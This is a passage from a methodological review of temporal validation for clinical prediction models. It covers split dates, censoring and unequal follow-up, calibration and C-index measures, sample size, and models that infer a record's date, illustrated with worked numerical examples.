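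The same applies to decision thresholds. Havlik and colleagues wanted to catch a third of emergencies and set their threshold using the training patients. On the test patients, it caught 49% (95% confidence interval 21% to 70%). Had they set the threshold on the test patients, they would have hit their target and hidden this uncertainty. They did adjust the threshold for the event rate over the preceding 180 days, which is legitimate if a live system could make the same adjustment from events it had already recorded.

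Once all these choices are final, researchers apply the model unchanged to the test patients. *Early prediction of anastomotic leakage within 24 h*, a study of leaks after bowel cancer surgery, locked its model in January 2024 and applied it to eligible patients treated from then until December 2025. *Development and validation of a nomogram* applied a breast cancer model and its threshold unchanged to 54 later patients. Researchers who adjust the model after a disappointing result and test it again have started to train on the test patients. Earlier work can compromise even a single test. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* read its main test results once, but its candidate settings came from an earlier search on a split in which some patients were in both sets.

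Researchers can let others check their work by storing, for every example, the data version, the set the patient was assigned to, the prediction time, and the input and outcome periods, as *Training and Scaling Compute-Optimal Physiological Waveform Foundation Models* (2026) does.

### Pretrained components

Many recent models include a component pretrained on other data, such as a language model that processes clinical notes. If that data extends past the split date, the test no longer simulates deployment on that date, even if the researchers split their own records correctly. For example, if the split date is the end of 2018, a language model trained on text from 2025 may have learned from the results of drug trials published after the split. A component pretrained on the hospital's own records may even have been trained on the test patients' outcomes.

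Akagi, Seki and colleagues, in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, avoided this by training their own model, which generates possible future medical records for patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. They trained it only on records from January 2011 to December 2022, then applied it to 195 covid-19 admissions in 2023. Some of those patients had earlier visits in the training data. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026) also stopped pretraining at the split date and allowed this overlap, on the grounds that a hospital would in practice use such a model on patients whose records it already has.

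Researchers often do not know exactly what data somebody else's model was trained on. For the cancer trial forecasts, a common proxy for this is the year in which a trial's results first appeared in the registry, but *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* argues that this fails as a test for memorisation. One difficulty is that a registry can show that a trial has stopped long before it shows the results. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls for test periods that begin strictly after all pretraining data end, though it also says the size of the leakage in real use remains largely unknown.

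That requirement is hard to meet for long prediction horizons. If a component's training data end in 2025, a clean test of five-year survival needs patients diagnosed after that, whose outcomes will not be complete until the 2030s. Until then, researchers can use an older version of the component, retrain it on data from before the split date, or leave it out and measure how much accuracy depends on it.

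### Which date to use

The best date to split by is normally the one on which clinicians would use the prediction.

| Date | Use that it imitates | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Planning care when doctors find the disease | Screening and new criteria can move it |
| Start of treatment | Estimating the outlook at the start of a therapy | Leaves out patients who die or refuse treatment first |
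| Admission | Decisions during a hospital stay | Many patients have several |
| Scan or test | Interpreting that result | May come years after diagnosis |
| First visit | Assessing a new patient | May come years before the disease, and depends on when the records begin |

Splitting by one date can cause problems when the model makes its predictions at another. Suppose a model reads follow-up scans, but researchers train it on patients diagnosed before 2018 and test it on the rest. The training set would then include a 2020 scan from a woman diagnosed in 2016, and that scan may reflect later equipment and care. For this model, they should split by scan date. The diagnosis date suits a model used at diagnosis because most patients have only one, and it comes before the treatment that the prediction may influence.

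Splitting by any start date can mislead if the dataset contains only completed cases. In *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026), the researchers first planned to split trials by start date. But their data included only trials that had finished or stopped, so those that started late were nearly all short. They split by completion date instead, which made the sets more alike. A hospital database limited to discharged patients has the same problem, because it includes only the short stays among last month's admissions. Splitting by discharge date is a poor solution there, because a doctor making a prediction on admission does not know the discharge date. It is better to include the unfinished stays, or to end the test period early enough for nearly all stays to have finished.

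### When the meaning of diagnosis changes

The date of diagnosis depends partly on medical practice. Xu and colleagues list screening sensitivity and diagnostic timing among the factors that can change over calendar time, and a change in either can alter the measured risk even when people's health has not changed.

Suppose a woman would have been diagnosed in March 2019, after noticing a lump, and died in June 2023, four years and three months later. A new screening programme finds the tumour in March 2018 instead, but treatment works no better and she dies on the same day. She now dies five years and three months after diagnosis, outside the five-year horizon. If this happens to many women, a model trained before the programme will overstate the five-year risk of those diagnosed after it starts. This is a real error that the hospital would see in use, but it doesn't show that treatment has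 improved. Screening also finds slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm, which lowers the average risk further.

Better scans can have a similar effect through staging. Suppose 100 patients have cancer that appears confined to one organ. Ninety of them have a 10% risk of death. The other ten have spread that the old scanner misses, and their risk is 40%, so 13 of the 100 die. Another 100 patients have visible spread, and 60 of them die. A new scanner then detects the hidden spread, so those ten patients are moved to the second group. The risk falls from 13% to 10% in the first group and from 60% to 58% in the second, though the total is still 73 deaths. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon. A model that had learned the old risk for each stage would now predict 78 deaths.

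Researchers can sometimes recode old records under new definitions. In a temporal validation, this is fair only if the new definition already existed on the split date, since otherwise nobody could have applied it then. Some changes make recoding impossible. In the questionnaire data of *When Copying Is Hard to Beat*, a new version of the form in August 2017 added the answer "confirmed" to the question about suspected infection. The earlier forms had no equivalent, and 61% of the later answers used it. *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders* handled a change of diagnostic coding system by excluding patients from 2008 to 2013, for whom the newer codes were not consistently available.

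### Patients who enter the data late

Some databases include patients only after an event that follows diagnosis, such as a genetic test of the tumour. A patient diagnosed years before the test must have survived long enough to have it, and this can badly distort a split by diagnosis date.

Suppose such a database opens in January 2014. Of 100 women diagnosed in January 2010, eight die each year, so 68 are alive to enter it. Another eight die in 2014, before a split date of 1 January 2015. Researchers who count from diagnosis find that 8 of 68 women, or 12%, died within five years. If another 100 women are diagnosed in January 2015, tested immediately and die at the same rate, 40 of them die within five years, and the risk appears to have more than tripled.

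One solution is to start both the prediction and the follow-up at the genetic test, and split the patients by test date. Another is to keep the diagnosis date but count each woman as at risk only from the day she entered the database, which statisticians call delayed entry. Delayed entry works only if women who have the test are otherwise similar to women who have survived equally long without it, so it doesn't work if doctors order the test because a cancer has returned.

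The intensive care study used the first method to handle a similar condition. It kept the 31,142 of 65,366 first stays that lasted at least 48 hours and started its predictions at 48 hours. The excluded patients included 1,994 who had died in intensive care before then. Starting follow-up at admission would have included two days that the remaining patients were certain to survive. The researchers state that the model is not intended for patients who die or leave before 48 hours.

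The term "temporal validation" can cause confusion because it has more than one meaning. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses it for a test that moves each person's index date one to five years after the start of their follow-up and keeps only people who have not yet had a cardiovascular event. This tests whether the model works later in a person's follow-up, but it does not separate earlier patients from later ones at a split date.

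### Patients on both sides of the split

A split by date can still put the same person in both the training and test sets. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* describes an earlier random split that assigned hospital stays instead of patients, which put 24 people in both sets. For a split by date, the researchers considered assigning each patient by the date of their first record. This kept the people separate but let the periods overlap, because someone first seen in 2016 and readmitted in 2021 brought 2021 data into training. The training data ran to January 2022, 13 months past the start of the test data in December 2020. The researchers instead required all of a patient's records to fall on one side of each cutoff and dropped the 38 of 2,694 patients whose records straddled one.

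Dropping 1.4% of patients probably did little harm there, but the same rule would badly bias a study of cancer survival. Nearly every patient diagnosed before the split date who survived beyond it has records on both sides, so dropping these patients would leave a training set made up largely of people who had died. The right method is to keep the survivors in training and cut off their records at the split date, as with Beth and Ella.

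Patient overlap between the training and test sets matters because a model can learn to recognise individual patients. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, measured this effect in forecasts of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, 12 hours ahead. Gaps in intensive care data are often filled by carrying the last measurement forward, which also makes a patient's records easier to match with one another. This method appeared to raise the AUC by 0.163 when hours from the same patient fell in both sets, but raised it by only 0.046 when all the test patients were new.

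Hendel also found that a calendar split did not solve the problem in other fields. In data on computer hard drives, 95% of the drives had records on both sides of the date, and the AUC was 0.041 higher when the training set included earlier records of the test drives. The intensive care data counted hours from the start of each stay, so Hendel could not test a calendar split on patients. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* advises separating the patients first when researchers cut data into many overlapping time windows.

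If a hospital will use its model on returning patients, it is realistic to test the model on some patients who are also in the training set, provided that the training data contain only what happened before the split date. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues, 2026) ranked patients on intravenous antibiotics by how likely they were to be stable enough for a review of whether they could switch to tablets, and split the data by admission date. In its American data, 10.9% of test admissions came from patients who were also in the training set. When the test was repeated without those admissions, every result stayed within its original confidence interval. Reporting both results lets readers see how the model performs on new patients.

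### Databases with shifted dates

The American data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. To protect privacy, its curators shift all of a patient's dates by a random amount, different for each patient. This preserves the interval between a patient's admission and death but not the order in which different patients arrived, so a split on the shifted dates would be close to a random split. The database gives the true period only as a three-year range, such as 2017–2019.

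Researchers have worked around this in several ways. Zhou and colleagues gave each patient the middle year of the group, which put the patients in 2009, 2012, 2015 and 2018. The intensive care study split between groups, but noted that an admission could still fall in a year next to its group. Ross and colleagues wanted to split at 1 January 2019, which falls inside a group, so they estimated admission dates from the database's "anchor year" and the month and day of the shifted admission, treating the anchor year as real. Other users of MIMIC-IV report that only the three-year group is real, so the order of admissions around that split date is uncertain.

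For deaths during a hospital stay, an error of a year or two in the arrival date can put some patients in the wrong set but does not change their outcomes. The error matters more for five-year survival. If researchers do not know whether a patient arrived in 2014 or 2016, they cannot tell whether a death three years later came before or after a split date of 1 January 2018, so they cannot reconstruct the outcomes as known on that date.

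## How shorter follow-up changes event counts and accuracy measures

When patients are split by diagnosis date, the training and test groups are hard to compare, even if every date is exact. The test patients were diagnosed most recently, so they have had the least time to die or relapse before the data cutoff. They therefore have fewer recorded events, even if their disease is just as dangerous as that of the training patients.

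Suppose a hospital diagnoses 1,000 patients with a cancer each year from 2016 to 2025, spread evenly through the year. Their hazard, the rate of death among those still alive, is constant at 0.10 per year. Nobody drops out, the data cutoff is the end of 2025, and the split date is the start of 2024. The patients and their care never change, so any difference between the training and test patients comes only from the length of follow-up.

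### The same risk, different event counts

With a hazard of 0.10, a patient's probability of dying within *a* years of diagnosis is 1 − exp(−0.10*a*). If *a* is the patient's potential follow-up, this is also the probability that the records show a death. In a group whose potential follow-up is spread evenly between *L* and *U* years, the average probability is

1 − [exp(−0.10*L*) − exp(−0.10*U*)] / [0.10(*U* − *L*)]

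For the test patients, *L* is 0 and *U* is 2, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.819)/0.2, or about 9.4%.

| Group | Potential follow-up | Patients | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, followed to the end of 2025 | 2 to 10 years | 8,000 | 3,491 (44%) |
| Training, outcomes as known on the split date | 0 to 8 years | 8,000 | 2,493 (31%) |
| Test | 0 to 2 years | 2,000 | 187 (9%) |

The proportion of deaths is nearly five times as high in the first group as in the test group, although every patient has the same risk. The difference disappears when the hospital divides deaths by time under observation. The first group has 3,491 deaths in about 34,900 years of observation and the test group has 187 in about 1,870 years, so both groups have 0.10 deaths per year of observation. A model trained to predict whether the records show a death, with no fixed horizon, would learn the 44% or the 31% and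 badly overstate the test patients' risk.

*Serial fibrosis-4 variability and longitudinal patterns are associated with incident heart failure* (Nagy, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar imbalance among 8,221 Hungarian patients with type 2 diabetes. The study split its data at 1 August 2023. Heart failure developed in 1,734 of 6,604 training patients (26%), compared with 77 of 1,617 test patients (5%). Follow-up ended by December 2025, so no test patient was followed for more than 29 months.

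The heart failure rate over the whole study was 35.8 cases per 1,000 years of observation. If the test patients entered evenly over those 29 months and had the same rate, about 70 would have developed heart failure by the end, close to the actual 77. The gap between 26% and 5% is therefore not evidence that the later patients were at lower risk. The training and test counts add up to all 1,811 cases recorded to the end of 2025, so the researchers apparently included training patients' outcomes from after the split date.

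### Two ways to mislabel recent patients

Many machine learning models predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as death within two years. To test one, researchers have to label each patient yes or no, and they can make two opposite errors with patients whose follow-up is incomplete.

The first approach is to count everyone without a recorded death as a survivor. In the example, the true two-year risk is 1 − exp(−0.20), or 18.1%, but the records show deaths for only 9.4% of the test patients. A perfect model would predict about 363 deaths, but the researchers would count 187. They would conclude that the model predicts almost twice as many deaths as occurred, and might wrongly halve every predicted risk.

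This error affects discrimination less. About 175 of the 1,813 apparent survivors will die before their two years are up. If the model ranks deaths above true survivors 80% of the time and does not distinguish early deaths from late ones, the AUC falls only from 0.80 to about 0.77. A researcher who looked only at the AUC could easily miss the problem.

Riley and colleagues test a recurrence model on German breast cancer data that record 299 recurrences among 686 patients, or 44%. After allowing for incomplete follow-up, the five-year risk was 51%. This was 1.27 times the risk the model predicted, so the average prediction was about 40%. Comparing that prediction with the unadjusted 44% would have missed most of the model's underestimate.

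The second error is to drop patients with incomplete follow-up but keep those who have already died. Suppose the hospital tests one-year predictions. All 1,000 patients diagnosed in 2024 have at least a year of potential follow-up, and about 95 of them die within a year of diagnosis. The 1,000 patients diagnosed in 2025 have less than a year of potential follow-up. About 48 of them have died by the cutoff, and the one-year outcomes of the other 952 are still unknown. If researchers keep the 48 and drop the 952, they count about 143 deaths among 1,048 patients, or about 14%. The true one-year risk is 9.5%, so a perfect model would seem to predict too few deaths.

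Of the patients diagnosed in October 2025, this test set can include only those who died, for example in November. This bias toward deaths grows as the prediction horizon gets longer.

### A shorter horizon or a later cutoff

The simplest remedy is Xu and colleagues' rule of using only patients whose potential follow-up covers the prediction horizon. For one-year predictions, the hospital would test on everyone diagnosed in 2024 and exclude everyone diagnosed in 2025, including the 48 who died. This gives the right answer, 9.5%, but leaves fewer deaths to study.

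| Prediction horizon | Test patients with enough potential follow-up | Expected deaths within the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1,500 | 73 |
| 1 year | 1,000 | 95 |
| 18 months | 500 | 70 |
| 2 years | Almost none | Almost none |

A shorter horizon keeps more patients in the test, but a smaller share of them die within it. When the hazard is low and steady, the number of usable deaths is highest at a horizon of about half the length of the test period, here one year. But a model that predicts one-year survival well may still be wrong about the second year, for example if it underestimates late relapses. Shortening the horizon fully solves the problem only if doctors can use the shorter-term prediction.

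Alternatively, the hospital could wait and move its data cutoff to the end of 2027. All 2,000 test patients would then have two years of potential follow-up, and about 363 would have died within two years of diagnosis, but even the most recent diagnosis would be two years old. The hospital could have the same number of deaths to analyze without waiting if it tested on patients diagnosed in 2022 and 2023, but it would have two fewer years of training data and would learn nothing about patients diagnosed since.

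*Dynamic evolution of readmission risk factors across short-, medium-, and long-term horizons*, a study of patients with type 2 diabetes, did not temporally validate its 365-day model. It could have done so with an earlier test period, because follow-up ran to July 2024 and patients admitted in the first half of 2023 had a full year of it. Patients admitted in the last months of 2023 had less than a year, yet the study included them in the data for the 365-day model and defined the comparison group as patients hospitalised only once in the study period. A small number of patients could therefore have been labelled as not readmitted when they were readmitted within 365 days but after follow-up ended.

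Even for the 30-day and 60-day horizons, follow-up was too short for some of the 2024 test patients. Those who left hospital in July could not have 30 days of follow-up by the end of that month. The published sensitivities are all multiples of one eleventh for the 30-day models and one thirteenth for the 60-day models, which implies that only 11 test patients were readmitted within 30 days and 13 within 60. At the earlier 30-day rate of 1.86%, about 37 of the 2,007 test patients would have been readmitted within 30 days. Roughly a sixth of the test patients lacked 30 days of follow-up, which can explain only a small part of the difference. Readmissions may have become rarer, or the hospital may have recorded them differently.

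With only 11 events, the study could not estimate accuracy precisely. The best model's AUC was 0.754, nearly the same as in the random split, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 0.91. Its calibration slope fell from 0.71 to 0.21. The researchers suggest that calibration may degrade on future data, but with so few events, the drop could also be due to chance.

### Observed risk from the Kaplan–Meier method

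Researchers can also keep patients with incomplete follow-up and use each patient's data for as long as the records last. In the Kaplan–Meier method, each time a patient dies, researchers calculate the proportion of patients still under observation who survived that moment. They multiply these proportions together to estimate survival. In the example, about 905 test patients are still under observation one year after diagnosis, so a death at that point would multiply the survival estimate by about 904/905. A patient diagnosed in July 2025 counts as under observation only for the first six months.

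On average, this gives the correct one-year risk of 9.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence). With only the 2024 patients, the margin would be 1.8 points, so the incomplete 2025 records add information. Much less information is available later in the curve. About 430 patients remain under observation at 18 months and 69 at 23 months, when the margin has grown to 3.1 points. At two years, the estimate depends on a few patients diagnosed at the start of January 2024.

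The method assumes that patients who leave observation have the same future risk as those who remain. With administrative censoring, patients diagnosed in 2025 must therefore have the same risk as those diagnosed in 2024. If a new treatment arrived in 2025, the first year of the curve would be based on both groups and the second year only on patients diagnosed in 2024, so the resulting two-year risk would not describe either group.

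The endocarditis study, *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding*, applies the method with a 180-day horizon. Of the 123 patients in its test group, 41 died within that period. Another nine were alive when last observed, before day 180. They were foreign nationals whose survival the researchers could not reliably check in the national database, so their censoring was unrelated to the data cutoff.

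Counting the nine patients with missing outcomes as survivors gives a risk of 33.3%, and dropping them gives 36.0%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 34.7%. The three figures are close because the horizon was short and few outcomes were missing. The model predicted an average risk of 27.3%, about 7.5 points below the Kaplan–Meier estimate, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −2.4 to 18.8 points. The 41 deaths were too few to establish whether the model underestimated risk in later patients.

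An overall comparison like this can hide errors that cancel out, such as predicted risks that are too low for some patients and too high for others. A common check is to divide patients into ten groups by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with its Kaplan–Meier risk. Riley and colleagues object that the number of groups and their boundaries are arbitrary, and that a single group can cover a wide range of high risks. The problem is worse with recent patients, because 187 deaths split among ten groups is fewer than 20 per group on average.

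They recommend a smooth curve instead, which requires an observed outcome for every patient, including those whose outcome is unknown. One way to supply it is with pseudo-values, which Riley, Collins and colleagues (2021) explain in *Minimum sample size calculations for external validation of a clinical prediction model*. Researchers calculate the Kaplan–Meier risk *F* for all *n* patients, then recalculate it without patient *i*. The pseudo-value measures how much that patient contributed:

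pseudo-value = *nF* − (*n* − 1)*F* without patient *i*

Suppose four patients enter a study of one-year survival. The first dies at three months, the second is followed for only six months, the third dies at nine months and the fourth survives the year. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival is 3/4 × 1/2, so the estimated risk of death is 62.5%. Without the second patient, it would be 66.7%. That patient's pseudo-value is therefore 4 × 0.625 − 3 × 0.667, or 0.5, halfway between survival (0) and death (1). The first, third and fourth patients have pseudo-values of 1, 1.5 and −0.5. Individual values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but their average here equals the Kaplan–Meier risk of 0.625. Researchers then fit a curve through the pseudo-values to show how observed risk changes with predicted risk. The method requires censoring to be unrelated to the patients' predictors.

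### Weighting for censoring

Another approach uses patients with known outcomes to represent similar patients whose outcomes are missing. As *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) explains, the records probably include a death that occurs soon after diagnosis, but a patient who lives for a long time is more likely to leave observation before dying. Known outcomes therefore include too many early deaths and too few long survivors. Researchers correct this by weighting each patient by 1 divided by the probability of still being under observation at the relevant time.

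In the example, half of the test patients have at least a year of potential follow-up, so each known one-year survivor gets a weight of 2. Three quarters have at least six months, so a death at six months gets a weight of 1.33. The 905 known survivors then count as 1,810 patients, and the 143 or 144 deaths count as 190. The weighted risk is 190 out of 2,000, or 9.5%. Without the weights, the same patients give the false figure of 13.7%.

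The same weights work for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where death counts as 1 and survival as 0. A lower score is better. But the weights become unstable near the end of follow-up. For example, a death one week before the two-year mark would count as about 104 patients. *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (Kvamme and Borgan, 2019) describes setting a maximum weight, which makes the score less erratic but introduces some bias.

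Kvamme and Borgan also found a more serious problem in data from a music streaming service, where the event was a customer leaving. They compared a survival model with a classifier that dropped customers from the data at the time of censoring. Dropping them is the second labelling error, and it made the classifier overstate the probability of leaving, increasingly so at longer horizons. Yet the classifier had the better weighted Brier score at those longer horizons. The usual weights assume that every customer has the same probability of censoring at a given time. When Kvamme and Borgan let the weights depend on each customer's characteristics, the classifier generally scored worse than the survival model, as it should, but it still scored better at the longest horizons.

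Weighting for censoring can fail to remove bias from the accuracy score in any dataset whose predictors reveal when a person entered, because the entry date determines the date of administrative censoring. The estimated probability of still being under observation then approaches 1 for people who entered early enough and 0 for everyone else. Deaths before censoring get a weight of 1 and survivors with incomplete follow-up get a weight of 0, so the weighted score reverts to the biased one.

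In the hospital example, a model that correctly gives everyone a 9.5% risk has a Brier score of 0.120 on the mislabelled one-year test set of 1,048 patients. A model that gives the 2024 patients a 9.5% risk and the 2025 patients a 100% risk has a better score, 0.082, because the only 2025 patients left in the set are those who died. A model that could infer the year of diagnosis would therefore score better by predicting certain death for the newest patients.

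Kvamme and Borgan's solution, the administrative Brier score, uses no weights. It includes every person whose potential follow-up reaches the horizon and excludes everyone else, even those who have had the event. In the example, the score includes all the patients of 2024, and the correct model scores 0.086. The method requires the potential censoring date of every person, including those who died. A hospital knows this date if the data cutoff is the only reason for censoring, but not if patients can move away or stop attending.

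Weights can account for patients who leave follow-up early only if leaving is unrelated to risk or the weights capture the relationship. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) points out that basing the weights on patients' characteristics may not fully solve the problem, because the model for the weights may be wrong and unrecorded factors may affect both censoring and outcome. The heart failure study had this difficulty because it lacked dates of death. Nagy and colleagues instead ended each patient's follow-up at the last recorded clinical activity or the end of 2025. Some patients with no further records had presumably died, and they may well have been at higher risk of heart failure than those who kept attending.

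### Ranking patients with unequal follow-up

The length of follow-up can also affect the C-index, because it determines which pairs of patients the index uses. A pair is usable only if the records show who had the event first. In the hospital's training data as known on the split date, the first death occurs within a year of diagnosis in about 43% of usable pairs, compared with about 89% in the test data.

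Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly when the first death comes within a year and 60% when it comes later. This is plausible because a blood test at diagnosis may predict deaths in the next few months better than deaths in the fifth year. The C-index is then about 0.78 for the test patients and 0.69 for the training patients, even if researchers use cross-validation to avoid overfitting. The model seems to have improved with time, although it is equally good for both groups.

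The standard version of the measure, Harrell's C-index, has this weakness because it does not adjust for the pattern of censoring. *A new discrimination measure for assessing predictive performance of non-linear survival models* (2025) notes that its bias increases with the censoring rate, and that a common time-dependent version has the same problem. Comparing two models on the same patients doesn't fully remove the bias. *Does a Developed Comorbidity Index Really Add Value?* (2026) explains that its size depends on how each model orders the patients, so the biases of two models generally do not cancel out.

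The remedy is to stop counting at a stated time and weight for censoring up to that point. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) defines the limited C-index as

C = P(risk of *i* > risk of *j* | *i* has the event before *j*, and by time *T*max)

With a limit of one year, the model above scores 0.80 in both groups. The limit has to be short enough for the group with the shorter follow-up. *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* sets this limit, *T*max, to the longest time observed in the training and validation sets. In a split by diagnosis date, that would be about eight years, while the test group would have been followed for at most two, so the limit would exclude no test pairs.

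These choices can change which model ranks highest. *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) compared several ways of calculating the C-index for the same models and found that the values depended on the combination of time limit and censoring weights. For some models, they also depended on how researchers reduced a predicted survival curve to a single risk score. Cox-type models were less sensitive. A C-index from a temporal validation is therefore hard to interpret without its time limit and weighting method. If doctors care about risk at a particular time, Riley and colleagues prefer a weighted AUC for that time. In the German breast cancer data, Harrell's C-index was 0.67 and the AUC at five years was 0.71.

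Nagy and colleagues tested whether repeated measurements of a liver score improved the prediction of heart failure. Harrell's C-index rose from 0.708 to 0.715, a difference of 0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.004 to 0.019). Both models had a Brier score of 0.035 at one year. A score this low does not necessarily show that the models predict well, because if about 4% of patients have the event, predicting a 4% risk for everyone already gives a score of about 0.04. Recent patients with short follow-up will usually produce low Brier scores, because few of them have had time for the event. The researchers advise caution because there were few events and follow-up was unequal.

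### How many events a test needs

These remedies correct for missing follow-up, but they don't supply the missing events. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on repeated samples from a large dataset. Like Steyerberg, they recommend at least 100 events, and they consider 200 or more ideal. The heart failure and endocarditis studies, with 77 and 41 events, both fall short of the minimum.

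The rule is only a rough guide. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, calculated that a test of the ISARIC 4C covid-19 model would need 949 patients with 408 events to estimate the calibration slope with a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide. In simulated tests of that size with a perfectly calibrated model, the observed risk at a given predicted risk mostly varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between tests. With 100 events, it varied by 20 to 25 points.

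That model predicts a yes-or-no outcome in hospital. With censoring, no simple formula is available, so the 2021 paper by Riley and colleagues uses simulation. Researchers specify how predicted risks vary among patients, when events occur and when patients leave observation. They then generate many artificial datasets, estimate the calibration slope in each, and adjust the dataset size until the average uncertainty meets their target.

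They applied this to a model that predicts whether a blood clot will recur within three years. They assumed that 17% of patients would have a recurrence and that the probability of censoring within three years was 72%.

| Target or assumption | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|
| Slope interval of 0.9 to 1.1 | 14,250 | 1,430 |
| Slope interval of 0.8 to 1.2 | 3,600 | 365 |
| Same interval, with 50% censoring | 2,400 | 300 |
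| Same interval, using a formula that ignores censoring | 1,203 | 203 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval for the calibration slope takes about four times as many patients. By the same rule, a test of this design with only 77 events would give an interval of roughly 0.56 to 1.44, which is too wide to distinguish a well-calibrated model from a seriously overfitted one. The formula that ignores censoring gives only a third of the number of patients needed, so a hospital whose newest patients nearly all have incomplete follow-up could include too few if it relied on that formula.

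The standard error of the slope depends on when events occur as well as how many there are. With 3,600 patients and the same three-year risk, it was 0.102 when recurrences came at a steady rate, 0.076 when most came in the first year, and 0.13 when most came in the third. Short follow-up misses late events, so a test on recent patients is least informative for diseases that relapse late.

The number of events needed also differs between models. *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* (2022) used the same method for a ten-year model of heart disease in women. It assumed 20% censoring and aimed for a slope interval of 0.85 to 1.15, which required about 24,000 patients but only 264 events. At that precision, the blood clot model would need more than 600 events.

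Researchers still rely on the rule of 100, which, as Riley and colleagues give it in their 2024 paper, requires at least 100 patients with the event and at least 100 without it. *Development and Validation of a Multivariable Prediction Model for Recurrent Osteoporotic Fractures* (2026) tested a model on 140 patients, 90 of whom had another fracture. It judged this sufficient because 90 is close to 100, although only 50 patients did not have another fracture.

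When the dataset already exists, researchers can estimate the precision its size allows instead of calculating the size needed for a target precision. This is easier for a split by diagnosis date than for most studies, because the hospital already has each patient's diagnosis date and so knows when administrative censoring will occur. Before training a model, the hospital can run the simulation for several split dates and horizons and choose a combination that leaves enough events in the test set.

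## Experiments on models that infer a record's date

A test with enough events and a suitable accuracy measure can still mislead if the model can infer how old each record is. Mammograms from 2014 and 2019 look slightly different because hospitals buy new machines and change their settings. Clinical notes, laboratory methods and diagnostic codes also change, so a model can infer a record's approximate date even if the date isn't an input. Recent patients have had less follow-up, so the date also helps predict which outcomes the dataset contains. A model can then score well by predicting how long a patient was observed instead of the patient's risk. Xu and colleagues, who proposed that follow-up should cover the whole prediction horizon, studied this problem in July 2026 and call it administrative-cutoff leakage.

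Medical images can contain a lot of this information. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks on 17,587 hip X-rays to predict fractures and 19 other facts about the patient or the hospital. The networks identified the scanner model perfectly (AUC 1.00), and their estimates of the year a doctor ordered the X-ray explained 39% of the variation in the true year. In the same study, a fracture detector did hardly better than chance once the patients were matched on scanner and other details. But models do not necessarily rely on such information. When Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar matching test on a hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues, its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer details to match on.

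### How the date becomes a shortcut

At the example hospital, which has 1,000 new patients a year from 2016 to 2025, every patient has the same hazard of 0.10 per year, so no model can legitimately rank them better than chance. Suppose the hospital tests a five-year model and excludes everyone whose five-year outcome is unknown at the end of 2025.

| Diagnosed | Known deaths within five years | Known five-year survivors |
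|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | 1,967 | 3,033 |
| 2021–2025 | 1,065 | 0 |

All the known survivors come from the earlier years. A model that has learned nothing about patients' health but gives higher risks to later patients therefore ranks all 1,065 later deaths above every survivor. It ranks the other 1,967 deaths above a survivor half the time by chance, so its AUC is (1,065 + 0.5 × 1,967)/3,032, or about 0.68.

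Harrell's C-index would stay at 0.5 here. It can compare an earlier patient with a later one only over the period when both were under observation, and each is equally likely to die first in that period. Xu and colleagues call this symmetric administrative censoring, because the cutoff ends follow-up in the same way for patients with and without the event.

Many datasets document events and good health differently, which can also distort the C-index. In breast screening, a pathology report shows a cancer soon after diagnosis, but a woman's records show that she is free of cancer only up to her last clear mammogram. Suppose Fay has a mammogram in January 2014, Gina has one in January 2018, and the records end in August 2020. If Gina develops cancer after two years, the pair counts toward the C-index because Fay's follow-up mammograms show that she was still healthy two years after hers. If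 Fay develops cancer after two years and Gina stays healthy, the pair counts only if Gina has another clear mammogram between January and August 2020. The usable pairs therefore include too many in which the woman screened later has the cancer, and a model can raise its C-index by giving women screened later higher risks. Xu and colleagues call this asymmetric censoring.

### Checks for the shortcut

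Xu and colleagues first train a separate model to predict a record's year from the same inputs, which shows whether the date can be recovered from them. They also calculate the share of records that are too recent for an *n*-year prediction, meaning those dated less than *n* years before the data cutoff.

The date-only AUC uses the date as the risk score, ranking later records as higher risk. It is 0.68 in the hospital example. Calculating it requires only dates and outcomes, not a trained model. A high value means that the date would help a model score well, but a particular model may not use it.

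To find that out, they take pairs of patients with similar observed outcomes and follow-up times but different dates, and calculate the share of pairs in which the model predicts a higher risk for the patient with the later date. They abbreviate this measure as OCDC. A value of 0.5 means the model predicts a higher risk for the later patient in half of the pairs, and a value near 1 means it does so in nearly all of them.

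### The simulation

Xu and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial records. Of the inputs, 96 were pure noise and a few others contained traces of the date, built from the formula

*x* = *r* × (date signal) + √(1 − *r*²) × noise

Everyone had a hazard of 0.07 per year, some people dropped out at random, and 57% of the records fell within five years of the cutoff. The model trained to recover the year had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance, when *r* was 0, and an AUC of 0.997 when *r* was 1.

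In both censoring scenarios, the true time of the event was unrelated to either the inputs or the date, so a correct five-year AUC would be 0.5. A control scenario added a real trend over time, making the hazard about 4.5 times as high for the latest records as for the earliest.

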